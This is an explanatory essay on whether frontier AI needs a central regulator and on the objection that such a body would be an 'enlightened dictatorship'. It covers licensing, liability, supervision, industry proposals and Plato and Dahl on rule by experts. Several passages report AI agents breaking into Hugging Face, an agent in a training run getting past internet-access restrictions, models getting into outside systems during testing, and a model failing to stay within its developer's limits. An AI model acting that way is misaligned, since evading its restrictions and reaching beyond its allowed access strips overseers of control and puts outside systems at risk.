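# Central regulation of frontier AI and the "enlightened dictatorship" objection

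## What a central AI regulator is, and what the objection to it says

A central AI regulator is a single public body that holds most of the power to set, check and enforce the rules for frontier AI in one jurisdiction. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the few companies that build them. Proposals typically give the regulator legal authority to demand information from these companies, inspect them and fine them. Stronger versions also let it decide whether a company may build or release a system. Critics object that this would be an enlightened dictatorship, in which a small expert elite, out of the public's reach, claims to know what is best for everyone. The phrase is shorthand for a type of objection that critics word in different ways. Some doubt the experts' knowledge, while others are more concerned about the concentration of power.

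### Which systems count as frontier AI

The definition covers only general-purpose systems. It may include a large language model that writes code, summarises contracts and explains chemistry, but not a program built solely to predict which molecules are toxic, however dangerous its results. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) narrow it further to highly capable general-purpose models that could threaten public safety on a large scale, for instance by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or by evading human control. They say "could" because many of the precautions they discuss apply before anyone knows what a new model can do. They also concede that their definition is too loose for a statute.

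A statute needs a threshold that companies can identify in advance. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described two options to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, he thought the easiest measure was compute, the computing power that goes into a model, with a threshold that could move up or down as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a test of capability, which he considered harder to apply but more accurate. His examples were a model that can manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs and a model that can help create novel biological agents. Under either test, he wanted open-source projects, individual researchers and start-ups to be exempt from the strictest rules.

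The choice of test affects how much power a regulator has. A company can count its own compute, but somebody has to judge whether a model manipulates people.

### Four properties that the debate runs together

AI regulation involves at least four separate choices, and a legislature can make each of them without making the others. People often argue for or against regulation as though it were a single choice.

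A rule is *binding* if breaking it has a legal consequence. A law that requires a company to publish a safety policy and follow it is binding in this sense, unlike a policy the company publishes voluntarily.

Enforcement can be *central*, with one body holding most of the power, or spread across courts, state attorneys general and the agencies that already oversee medicine, banking or consumer protection.

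The enforcer can have *discretion*, meaning room to decide case by case what a rule requires. A duty to keep risk at an acceptable level gives officials a lot of discretion, because they decide what is acceptable. They have little when enforcing a duty to report every serious accident within a fixed number of days, once the law has defined "serious".

Finally, a rule can act *ex ante*, before harm occurs, or *ex post*, after it. Senator Lindsey Graham gave an example of each at the hearing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to license a nuclear power plant before anyone can build it, whereas anyone can make a ladder, and a buyer can sue if it is faulty.

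An exchange at the same hearing shows that a rule can have some of these properties without the others. Altman suggested a policy that generated images should always carry a notice saying they were generated, and Senator Mazie Hirono replied that this would not take "an entire licensing scheme". If Congress made this policy law, it would be binding, because leaving off the notice would bring a penalty, and ex ante, because it would apply whether or not an image had deceived anyone. But officials would have little discretion, because they would only check whether an image carried the notice, and the fifty state attorneys general could enforce the law without a central body.

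The enlightened dictatorship objection applies much more strongly to some of these properties than to others. Few people would call a law against fraud dictatorial merely because it is binding. The objection becomes serious when enforcement is central, discretionary and ex ante together, because one group of officials then uses its own judgement to decide what a company may do before anything has gone wrong. A licensing agency with broad standards has all three features. An agency that only keeps a public register of large models is just as central but has hardly any discretion, so the objection barely applies to it.

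### What a regulator could do to a company

Enforcement powers range from asking questions to seeking prison sentences. Regulators in other industries already have most of these powers. Many of the precedents below were collected by Anderljung and colleagues, mainly from finance. The entry on emergency stops draws on the Senate testimony of Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who appeared beside Altman.

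| Power | What it allows | Precedent or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Requiring a company to report on its models, its tests or its accidents | US securities law obliges companies to file annual and quarterly financial reports |
| Inspection | Demanding records, visiting sites, ordering an audit | EU data-protection law gives authorities powers of investigation |
| Fines | Charging a company for a breach, often with a public announcement | Financial authorities in the US and EU name those they sanction for market abuse |
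| Corrective orders | Telling a company to change a product or practice, or to remove the people responsible | The US Securities and Exchange Commission can bar people from serving as directors of listed companies |
| Licensing | Making permission a condition of building or releasing a system, and withdrawing it after a breach | EU banks need authorisation, and supervisors can revoke it |
| Emergency stop | Halting development, or pulling a released system, at once | Marcus asked for a monitoring agency with "authority to call things back" |
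| Criminal penalties | Exposing individuals to prosecution and prison | US law punishes insider trading and securities fraud with criminal sentences |

The order is rough, since a large enough fine can hurt a company more than a light licence condition. Regulators also normally need prosecutors and courts to obtain a criminal penalty. Every row below the first two depends on those two, because a regulator cannot punish what it does not know about.

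Licensing differs from the regulator's other powers because the company has to act first. To fine a company, a regulator must find and prove a breach. Under a licensing rule, the company must satisfy the regulator, and until it does, the regulator can block a release by doing nothing. A licence can cover deployment or development. Under a deployment licence, the company may build a model but needs permission to release it widely, much as a drug needs approval before sale. Under a development licence, the company would need permission before building the model. Much of the dispute over central regulation is about these two licences, and far less is about disclosure.

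### Enlightened absolutism and why critics invoke it

Historians use the term "enlightened absolutism" for a kind of monarchy in eighteenth-century Europe in which the ruler kept absolute power and claimed to use it for his subjects' welfare, guided by Enlightenment ideas. Frederick II, who ruled Prussia from 1740 to 1786, is the standard example. The editors' introduction to his *Essay on the Forms of Government* credits him with abolishing torture, favouring religious tolerance and modernising the bureaucracy. It also calls him a staunch advocate of absolute monarchy whose basic aim was a stronger Prussian state. Joseph II, sole ruler of the Habsburg lands from 1780 to 1790, made faster and more sweeping reforms. The maxim usually associated with him is "everything for the people, nothing by the people", and he announced so many changes with so little support that revolts broke out.

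Frederick set out the theory in his 1777 essay *Forms of Government and the Duties of Rulers*. He called the sovereign the "principal servant of the State" and compared him to the head, which must see and think for the whole body. A sovereign therefore had to know his country's resources, commerce and people in detail, and Frederick thought an ignorant ruler caused as much suffering as a malicious one. He also wanted one person to direct the government, because he thought ministers left to themselves would pursue different aims and each would undo his predecessor's work. The sovereign was to govern as if he might have to account to the citizens for his rule at any moment, although they had no power to hold him responsible.

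Critics of a central AI regulator see the same combination in it: officials who mean well, claim to know more than the people they govern, and are not accountable to them. They object that even well-meaning experts make mistakes, and that the people harmed have no way to correct the experts. The worry that many agencies would place conflicting demands on AI companies is a modern counterpart to Frederick's argument for a single helmsman.

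People disagree about how well the comparison fits. Frederick inherited his office and ruled a whole country, whereas a legislature would create an AI regulator to oversee one industry and could amend its powers or abolish it.

The comparison can also count against the companies. Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay by a professor of political economy, applies it to Anthropic, an AI developer that has published a "constitution" for its model Claude. Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the document and can rewrite it, so the document's good values last only as long as the company chooses to keep them. Frederick's successors were likewise free to drop his. The essay proposes enforcement by somebody Anthropic does not control, whether a court, a regulator or an independent trust. On this reading, the history of enlightened absolutism is a reason to give outsiders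 power over AI companies, but the essay leaves open who would check a public regulator that held such power.

### How the dispute began in 2023

The current argument over a central regulator took shape in the United States within about two months. On 16 May 2023 the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology and the Law heard from Altman, Marcus and Christina Montgomery of IBM. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI but might regulate it anyway, and badly. He then asked each of them for two or three reforms they would make as "queen or king for a day".

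Altman first proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He also proposed safety standards, including tests of whether a model can replicate itself and escape into the wild, and audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency. PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) described the proposal as a US or global agency. Marcus wanted a safety review before wide release, like the US Food and Drug Administration's, and monitoring afterwards. Montgomery instead favoured rules for particular high-risk uses of AI, enforced by existing regulators. When Graham asked whether there should be an agency for the technology itself, she said she didn't think so, though she allowed that some tools might need a licence.

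Other remarks that day anticipated the objection. Graham wanted an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress", and joked that this should be easy to create. He was making an ordinary argument for delegation, that elected lawmakers should hand decisions to unelected officials who know more and can act faster. People who fear rule by experts object to that argument when the powers are large. Kennedy also asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules himself. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people. People have argued ever since about whether the industry would end up choosing its own overseers.

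Altman (2023) put the idea more cautiously in his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, which asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" above a crucial threshold of capabilities. He suggested that a broad range of experts and organisations should develop the safety standards and keep them up to date. Licensing would let the government refuse to license a model, whereas with registration it would only learn that the model exists.

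In July 2023, Anderljung and 23 colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published a paper setting out options for enforcement, including licences. They took no position on which agency should hold the powers. On 10 July, Howard (2023) replied in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that licensing would leave the final decision to "an undemocratic licensing board". His title refers to the Enlightenment, which he associates with openness and broad participation. He fears that central control would undo both.

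Altman later changed his position. Fortune (2025) called his Senate testimony of May 2025 "worlds away" from his appearance two years earlier, and Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, reported that he and three other technology executives urged lawmakers to take a hands-off approach. The case for a central regulator has lost its best-known early advocate, but it is probably no weaker without him, since his advocacy had always raised questions about his motives.

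### Two questions and three positions

The dispute involves two questions that people tend to answer together. The practical question is whether binding rules for frontier AI need a central regulator with enforcement powers. The question of legitimacy is whether such a regulator would deserve to be called an enlightened dictatorship. Answering one doesn't settle the other, because a central regulator could be necessary even if it held too much unchecked power, and a perfectly accountable one could still be the wrong tool.

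Three positions compete over these questions:

- Supporters of a central regulator hold that the dangers of frontier AI are grave enough, and hard enough to reverse, that one public body must be able to check developers and stop them in time.
- Those who raise the enlightened dictatorship objection hold that no small group of experts knows enough, or can be trusted enough, to exercise such power over everyone else.
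- Advocates of dispersed enforcement want binding rules as well, but would have many bodies enforce them, among them courts, states, existing agencies and private verification organisations that governments license.

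## The case for a central regulator with enforcement powers

Supporters of a central regulator want a public body to be able to stop a dangerous AI system before it does irreparable harm. Their case holds only if companies have too little reason to prevent that harm themselves, even under the threat of lawsuits.

### Standards, visibility and compliance

Anderljung and colleagues base the case on three problems with frontier models. Dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, and developers may miss them before release. Once a model is in wide use, its developer cannot reliably stop people from misusing it. Models also spread quickly, and anyone who steals or downloads a copy may be able to bypass its safeguards. If a regulator waits for proof of harm, it may therefore be too late to recall the model.

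The paper's answer has three building blocks, starting with safety standards. AI researchers, safety and ethics experts, academics and consumer representatives would develop these together and keep revising them. Companies would try out practices, the better practices would become national or international standards, and some of those would eventually become law. As initial standards, the paper suggests that developers test each model for dangerous capabilities and for how reliably it does what its users intend, and let outside experts examine it. Developers should then decide how to release the model based on the risks found, and keep monitoring it afterwards.

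The paper uses imaginary personal assistants to illustrate how risk would determine release. One can help create vaccines but can also predict which forms of a pathogen would escape immunity. It might be released only with strong safeguards, such as identity checks on customers. Another can design a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic and order its manufacture by itself. Its developer should not release it and should consider deleting it. Where tests are inconclusive, the paper suggests extra restrictions and a period of careful monitoring, perhaps a year.

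The next building block is visibility, which means that the regulator knows what the companies are doing. Companies could volunteer information at first, but the law could also require them to report it, provide for audits and protect employees who reveal safety problems. Because the reports would contain secrets worth stealing, the regulator should collect only what it needs and share it with few people.

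The remaining block is compliance, for which the options, from least to most strict, are voluntary certification, penalties from a supervisory authority, and licences. Voluntary certification helps to establish good practice, but Anderljung and colleagues doubt that it is enough for frontier models. They reserve licences for the riskiest activities, and only where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. In 2023 they warned that licensing the models of the day could impose burdens out of proportion to their risks.

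It also gives reasons for a licence to cover development as well as release. Somebody could steal a model before its release. Developers use unreleased models internally, test them on small groups, and may never intend to release some of them widely. US rules for experimental aircraft and for laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens already apply at the development stage. These laboratories must register, assess who might gain access, follow handling rules and accept inspections. In 2026, models from OpenAI and other developers got into outside systems during testing, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. A licence for release alone might not have covered those tests, though officials who licensed development might not have spotted the problem either.

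Anderljung and colleagues already acknowledge several of the dangers that critics raise. Regulation is supposed to move power from private companies to governments that answer to the public, but a government, especially a corrupt or authoritarian one, could abuse the power to decide who builds advanced AI. The paper leaves open which checks would prevent this and the minimum power a regulator would need. It warns that licences could concentrate power in the companies that hold them. Its authors also expect a continuing risk of regulatory capture, because much of the expertise is inside the industry. Their suggestions include waiting periods before former officials can work for the companies they regulated, and rotating officials between roles.

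The rules themselves also raise concerns. An agency that keeps its own list of dangerous capabilities may keep adding to it, which the paper calls "regulatory creep". A legislature could try to limit this by naming the factors the agency must consider. Rules written too early may lock in bad requirements, and strict ones may drive companies abroad. These concessions leave a conditional proposal that starts with standards and reporting, and adds the powers critics fear most only if evidence of grave risk accumulates and milder methods look inadequate.

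### Why one company may not act alone

A regulator would have little to do if companies took these precautions on their own. Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy, argued that private AI companies "lack the right incentives to address this risk fully". In 2024 his advocacy group drafted a model bill for a single AI administration with emergency powers, and his remark appears in *RTFB*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the bill.

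Competition can have this effect even on companies that would rather be careful. Suppose companies A and B are about to release similar models. Each can release its model now or test it for six months first. The table uses invented figures for each company's expected profit, in billions of dollars, after allowing for what an accident would cost that company.

| | B tests first | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
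| **A tests first** | A earns 5, B earns 5 | A earns 1, B earns 4 |
| **A releases now** | A earns 4, B earns 1 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

Both companies do best if both test, but A has to choose without knowing what B will do. If B tests, A earns 5 by testing and 4 by releasing, so it should test. If B releases now, A earns 1 by testing and 2 by releasing, so it should release. B is in the same position. Unless each is fairly confident that the other will test, both may release and earn 2 instead of 5. A binding rule would give them that confidence. The regulator would rarely have to punish anyone, because a company that knows its rival must test wants to test too.

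The problem is harder if a head start is worth more. If the profit from releasing alone rises from $4 billion to $6 billion, each company does better by releasing now, whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Binding only the rival no longer helps, because a company would then gain $1 billion by releasing while its rival tested. The rule has to bind both companies, and the penalty has to exceed that $1 billion. The more breaches the regulator misses, the larger the penalty has to be. If it catches only half, the fine must exceed $2 billion.

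This reasoning is a better argument for binding rules than for a central regulator. Courts or several agencies could impose the same fine, provided they could detect the breach and the rule covered every serious competitor. A rival in a country without the rule could still release first. The table also leaves out the people an accident would hurt. Two companies might both be willing to release at everyone else's risk, in which case neither would want a rule.

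### Pledges and pauses in 2026

Two companies' decisions in 2026 offer a rough test of the argument. In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will use as its models improve. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Version 2.1 of the policy had already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones.

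Anthropic's change fits the table closely. A company that expects its rival to release does better by releasing too, and Anthropic now makes its own restraint subject to a similar condition. Supporters of regulation conclude that a safeguard should not depend on a document the company can rewrite. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* proposes an independent body with statutory authority to set and enforce the standards. But a company can drop a pledge and still be cautious. In August Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

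OpenAI went further, though no law required it to. Over the summer its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a repository of AI models, and OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past restrictions on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. The company then paused all other training of its most capable models, along with much of their testing and use, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). It also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) said the model had not reliably stayed within OpenAI's limits in internal tests.

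These decisions rule out the simplest version of the argument, in which companies never accept a costly delay unless the law makes them. The table can still fit them if its figures change. A company that has just found a fault in its own model should expect less profit from releasing it, and if that profit falls low enough, the company should hold the model back whatever its rivals do. OpenAI also had reasons for caution that would not apply to a problem nobody had heard of. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, as The Business Times noted, and lawmakers were discussing new rules after the break-in.

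OpenAI still decided what counted as a fault and when to resume. Supporters of a regulator worry most about a danger that only the company knows about and that would mainly harm other people. Neither company's conduct in 2026 shows what would happen in that case.

### Why lawsuits may not be enough

Companies in most industries face another pressure to be careful, which is liability, the duty to pay for the harm they cause. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell set out four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation:

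- Who knows more about the risk. If companies understand it better than officials do, liability lets them choose the right precautions themselves.
- Whether the company could pay for all the harm. If it could not, it has too little reason to prevent it.
- Whether the company would actually face a lawsuit. It may escape one if the harm is spread thinly over many people, takes years to appear or is hard to trace.
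- What each system costs to run. Courts spend money mainly when harm leads to a claim, whereas a regulator has to check companies that never harm anyone.

A company's ability to pay matters most in the argument about catastrophes. Suppose a firm worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of harm, and could remove the risk for $1 billion. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the precaution is worth ten times its cost. But a court cannot take more than the firm has, so the firm's expected liability is at most 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million. A firm that considers only its own money will not spend $1 billion to avoid an expected loss of $100 million, even if it knows the exact risk and is sure it would lose the case.

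In general, such a firm takes a precaution only if it costs less than *p* × min(*H*, *W*), where *p* is the probability of the harm, *H* is its size and *W* is what the firm is worth. The precaution is worthwhile for society if it costs less than *p* × *H*. The two tests differ only when the harm is larger than the firm's worth, so the argument applies to catastrophes but hardly to ordinary accidents.

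The gap depends heavily on the firm's size. At the same risk, a firm worth more than $100 billion would spend the $1 billion. The leading AI developers are worth more than that on paper, so the gap is narrower for them than in the example, but it remains. A precaution costing $9 billion would still be worthwhile for society, but only a firm worth more than $900 billion would pay for it. A disaster on this scale would probably also destroy much of the firm's value before its victims could claim any of it.

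The case for regulation is also stronger because developers might escape lawsuits over harm their models help cause. If criminals use several models to plan an attack, victims may be unable to prove which one made the difference. One argument against regulation is that developers usually know more about their own models than officials do. The cost of running a regulator is normally another, but it matters less here because only a few companies build frontier models.

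Shavell thought that regulation and liability would often work best together. Compulsory insurance and similar measures might make liability more effective. Anderljung and colleagues propose a threshold similar to the one in the example. They want to regulate only models that could cause harm too serious to remedy adequately afterwards.

### Supervision and the discretion it requires

If companies know more than officials, a regulator needs a way to learn from them. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post for the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Wills proposes doing this through supervision, which governments already use for banks. A law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model above a set amount of compute, unless the developer agreed to supervision.

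Supervisors would begin with regular reports on a company's activities, safety measures and test results. They could then read internal documents and risk assessments, sit in on meetings and interview employees at any level, all without first opening a formal investigation. This would let them learn about capabilities the company had not announced and how it was using its own AI systems internally, which an inspector who saw only finished products would miss.

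Supervisors would match their response to what they found. At first they might give informal advice and pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they saw a serious risk, they could require changes to a system, delay its release or, in extreme cases, revoke the company's licence. Wills sees this flexibility as the main advantage over a fixed rulebook. Many of the most serious risks are still speculative, and officials could watch for them without imposing strict rules before anyone knows which rules are needed. Companies would also have a reason to cooperate, because supervisors could treat them more leniently if they were open.

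Because supervision is central, discretionary and ex ante, the enlightened dictatorship objection applies to it in full. Wills acknowledges many of the problems. Supervisors may make arbitrary or biased decisions, and companies may not know how to comply. Officials may defer too much to an industry that pays far better than the government, or be overzealous and block useful products. Their access to company secrets would also make them a target for hackers.

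Wills therefore argues in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the longer article behind the post, that governments should use supervision only under three conditions: no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim, the aim matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision can achieve it. He believes frontier AI meets all three. The first condition is the most demanding, because he has to show that reporting duties, audits and liability would fail even in combination. The argument from Shavell shows only that liability can fail by itself.

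Wills's proposal is modelled on banking. Tarullo (2026), a former governor of the US Federal Reserve, points out that Congress has never specified how safe supervision should make banks. Congress cannot want banks to take no risk, because they would then lend far less to households and businesses. Supervisors have therefore used their own judgement about which practices to stop. When banks failed in the spring of 2023, supervision was easy to blame, since critics can attribute almost any bank failure at least partly to it. AI supervisors would have the same problem if a legislature told them only to keep risk acceptable. They would have to decide how much risk the public should bear, and nobody could easily tell whether they had done their job well.

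### Regulating companies instead of models

A regulator needs a rule for deciding whom to supervise. Wills suggests starting with the developers of the most capable systems, identified by compute or another technical measure. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should target companies rather than models. Their rules would apply to a large developer because of its characteristics and spending, and would cover its risky activities as a whole.

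Their main objection to a compute threshold is that it goes out of date. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. OpenAI then released o1, which improved its answers by working on each question for longer. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet the bill almost certainly would not have covered it. Companies and officials could also keep arguing about which computing to count. Failed training runs use compute, as does generating artificial training data, and a model that keeps learning after release never quite finishes training.

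A legislature could instead regulate any model that turned out to have dangerous properties. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would give developers a reason not to look for them. Dangerous properties are also likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to identify.

One illustrative test would apply the rules to any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or planned to do so in the current one. Legislators can follow a company's spending more easily than the technical details of its models, and the test would spare start-ups. It would also let the rules cover dangers that no single model creates. For example, a developer may guard a valuable algorithm badly, an employee may sabotage its safety systems, or dozens of small models may together do something that none could do alone.

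Ball and Ramakrishnan respond to two objections. The first is that a company might split its spending between subsidiaries to stay below the limit, but courts and bank regulators already have ways of treating connected companies as one. The second, that dangerous capabilities will spread to smaller developers, is harder to answer. They reply that rules for the largest companies would still be necessary, but admit that they have no very good answer for everyone else. Strict controls on who may possess or use powerful models might become tempting, but would seriously threaten personal liberty.

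Ball and Ramakrishnan specify whom to regulate but not how much power the regulator should have. A developer's duties could range from regular disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear power plants undergo. Between these, a developer might have to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to its board, or bring in independent auditors before risky decisions. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they may disagree about which to choose. Their paper therefore supports Wills on the value of looking at a whole company, but it doesn't commit them to giving officials the kind of discretion he favors.

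AI companies now disagree about which test should decide who is regulated. Anthropic's framework of June 2026 covers developers that both train very large models and pass a financial threshold, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). OpenAI wants rules based on what a model can do rather than on the size of the company, as NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reported.

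### Who now asks for binding rules

OpenAI's request changed its position again. Altman had asked for a licensing agency in 2023 and a hands-off approach in 2025. On 9 September 2026 the company's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety rules and promised to support state laws until Congress acted. He wanted common testing standards, independent assessment, better cybersecurity and compulsory reporting of serious incidents. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds "pre-deployment evaluation gates", or tests before release. If a public body decided whether a model had passed, such a gate would work much like a deployment licence.

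OpenAI supports binding rules for frontier AI, but it has an interest in the outcome. NDTV reported that critics close to the White House argue such rules would protect the largest developers and raise costs for smaller rivals. OpenAI in effect replied by asking for rules that cover only the handful of companies with the most powerful models and exempt openly released models. Its support shows that it thinks it could operate under binding rules, which weakens the claim that they would cripple the industry, but it is poor evidence that the rules OpenAI prefers would be strict enough.

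Groups with no AI products to sell have made firmer demands. On 16 September a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen wrote to the leaders of the US Senate. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition asked for enforceable safety standards set by government rather than companies, compulsory independent audits, and continued freedom for states to pass stricter laws. Later that month Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and other technology executives signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal and external safety audits. Trump has encouraged "self-policing", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

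The coalition's letter asks for binding rules but not for a central regulator. Some members of Congress do want one. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), by December 2026 there were three serious frontier AI bills that would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and one of the bills would require a licence for release. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* cautions that a presidential veto or a Senate filibuster could stop many AI proposals from becoming law.

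Google has backed a more industry-led central body. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for US stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, defends the idea partly because of pay. Good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year, and he doubts that Congress would let civil servants earn that much. Every US frontier developer would have to join, but independent members would outnumber industry members on the board. A federal agency would approve the rules and could write its own if the industry body failed to act. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary regulator the same advantages, and he treats regulatory capture as a design problem.

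He also makes an argument relevant to the charge of dictatorship, which is that the US government has already stopped a release without a regulator. After Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. In August, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, the administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for frontier developers and declined to publish it. Supporters of a central regulator can therefore argue that without one, officials will keep the power to stop a model and use it case by case, under rules the public cannot read.

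## The case against rule by experts who claim to know best

Critics of a central AI regulator often give several reasons at once. They say that nobody chose the officials, that the officials will make mistakes, that companies will win them over, and that enforcement will end in mass surveillance. Put together as one argument, the objection runs:

1. A central AI regulator would let a small group of officials decide for everyone which AI systems may exist and how much risk is acceptable.
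2. Its supporters justify this by claiming that the officials know more than other people and would act for the common good.
3. Officials should hold such power only if the people affected have authorised them, they know enough to use it well, they will go on using it for the public's benefit, and they can enforce their decisions without controlling ordinary life.
4. The officials of a central AI regulator would fail at least one of these conditions.
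5. So no legislature should create one.

The objection has four strands, one for each condition in premise 3. The conclusion follows if any one of these conditions fails, and no strand depends on another. For each strand, the table gives an invented case in which the other three are false.

| Strand | What critics claim | A case where only this claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Nobody gave the experts the right to decide | Scientists take over the licensing of a few large companies without any law or vote, and decide every case honestly and correctly |
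| Knowledge | The experts do not know enough | An elected legislature sets up an honest agency, which bans a harmless model because its tests overestimate what the model can do |
| Abuse or capture | The experts will misuse the power, or serve somebody else's interests | Officials with a legal mandate and accurate tests delay a start-up's licence to help a company they hope to join |
| Spread | Enforcement will reach into ordinary life | Honest, competent and lawfully appointed officials learn that people are training banned models at home, and start to monitor personal computers |

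Fixing one failure may not fix the others. A legislative vote would give the scientists a mandate, but it wouldn't make the tests more accurate, and accurate tests wouldn't stop an official from doing favours.

Premise 3 is too strict. Every agency makes mistakes and some officials abuse their powers, so the premise would rule out nearly all regulation. Critics need the weaker claim that a central AI regulator would do worse than the alternatives. One alternative is to leave the same decisions to the executives of a few companies, whom the public did not choose either. The philosophers behind the objection offer little help with that comparison, because they mostly compared rule by experts with self-government.

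### Plato's guardians and Dahl's reply

Plato argued in the *Republic* that the best state would have philosophers as rulers, whom he called guardians. In *On Democracy*, the political scientist Robert Dahl (1998) describes guardianship, or rule by such experts, as the major rival to democratic ideas throughout history. In his account, guardians can agree that everyone's good counts equally and claim only to know better how to achieve it.

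The argument for guardianship relies on comparisons with other experts. Patients trust physicians, and passengers trust pilots. Parents decide for their children, and most adults regret some of the decisions they made for themselves. Defenders of guardianship reason that if people already let experts make choices on which their lives depend, they should be willing to let experts govern.

Dahl replies that a patient who follows a doctor's advice keeps the power to refuse treatment. Delegating some decisions to experts is different from giving up final control over the major ones. A patient also decides only for herself, whereas a government imposes its decisions on everyone and can imprison those who disobey.

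Dahl also denies that governing is a science. Protecting a wilderness may eliminate mining and timber jobs. An economist can estimate how many, but economics can't determine how many jobs are worth losing to protect the wilderness. Even when people agree on the aim, they usually disagree on the means, and Dahl doubts that any group has the expert knowledge to settle such questions.

Good rulers would need to resist the temptations of power as well as know a great deal. Dahl expects that guardians who began wise and honest would abuse their position within a few years or generations. Somebody would also have to choose the first guardians and their successors, and find a way to dismiss bad ones. If the guardians chose their own successors, rule by the most talented could become rule by a few people who were born into power.

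In *The democracy and substantive justice*, Shaveko rejects Dahl's case. Shaveko argues that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of than others, and therefore questions whether universal suffrage is morally valid. Shaveko may be right about the differences between people, but the argument doesn't solve Dahl's practical problem. Citizens who disagree about what good government is will also disagree about who is good at it.

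Dahl's conclusion is narrower than critics of AI regulation need. He holds that no adults are so much better qualified than the rest that they should have "complete and final authority over the government of the state". An AI regulator would have authority over one industry, and a legislature could overrule it. His argument still counts against an agency whose decisions are final in practice, for example because it keeps its reasoning secret or because nobody can reverse the results.

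### Nuclear weapons as a test of guardianship

To Dahl, nuclear weapons seemed the best case for guardianship, because few policies are as complicated and none could harm as many people. He examined this case in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, and the lecture published in *Las armas nucleares* (Dahl 1985) is an extract from that book. Many people now also describe frontier AI as highly technical and potentially catastrophic.

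True guardians would need moral understanding, technical knowledge and what Dahl calls virtue, the will to pursue the public good. He lists five questions on which nuclear policy depends: whether nuclear war can ever be justified, whether threatening it as a deterrent is permissible, when to use the weapons, what to aim them at, and when surrender would be better than fighting on. Each calls for moral as well as technical judgement. A weapons expert's training does not improve his moral judgement, and Dahl suspects it may even dull his moral sense.

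He also faults the experts' technical judgement. Specialists have to learn so much about one subject that they remain ignorant of others, and they rely on assumptions about how the world tends to work that are not really scientific. One of his examples is the American decision to put several independently aimed warheads on each missile. Critics used common sense to predict that the Soviet Union would do the same and that arms control would become harder. The Soviet Union did follow, and by the mid-1980s the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides go back to single warheads. In another lapse, as late as 1982 the warning centre for North American air defence had no reliable emergency power supply.

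Dahl's strongest argument concerns risk. He borrows an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme would save 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, so on average it would also save 200. Most people choose the certain programme when the options are described this way, but prefer the gamble when the same options are worded differently. Sophisticated respondents switch as often as naive ones.

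Dahl then imagines two nuclear strategies. The first has a good chance of preventing war indefinitely, but if war came, it would kill almost every American. The second is much less likely to prevent war, but a war would kill about a quarter of the population. Dahl gives no probabilities, but if the chance of war were 10% under the first strategy and 40% under the second, expected deaths would be about 10% of the population either way. People who most fear the end of the nation will prefer the second strategy, and people who most want to avoid any nuclear war will prefer the first. An expert could correct the probabilities but could not show that either preference was wrong.

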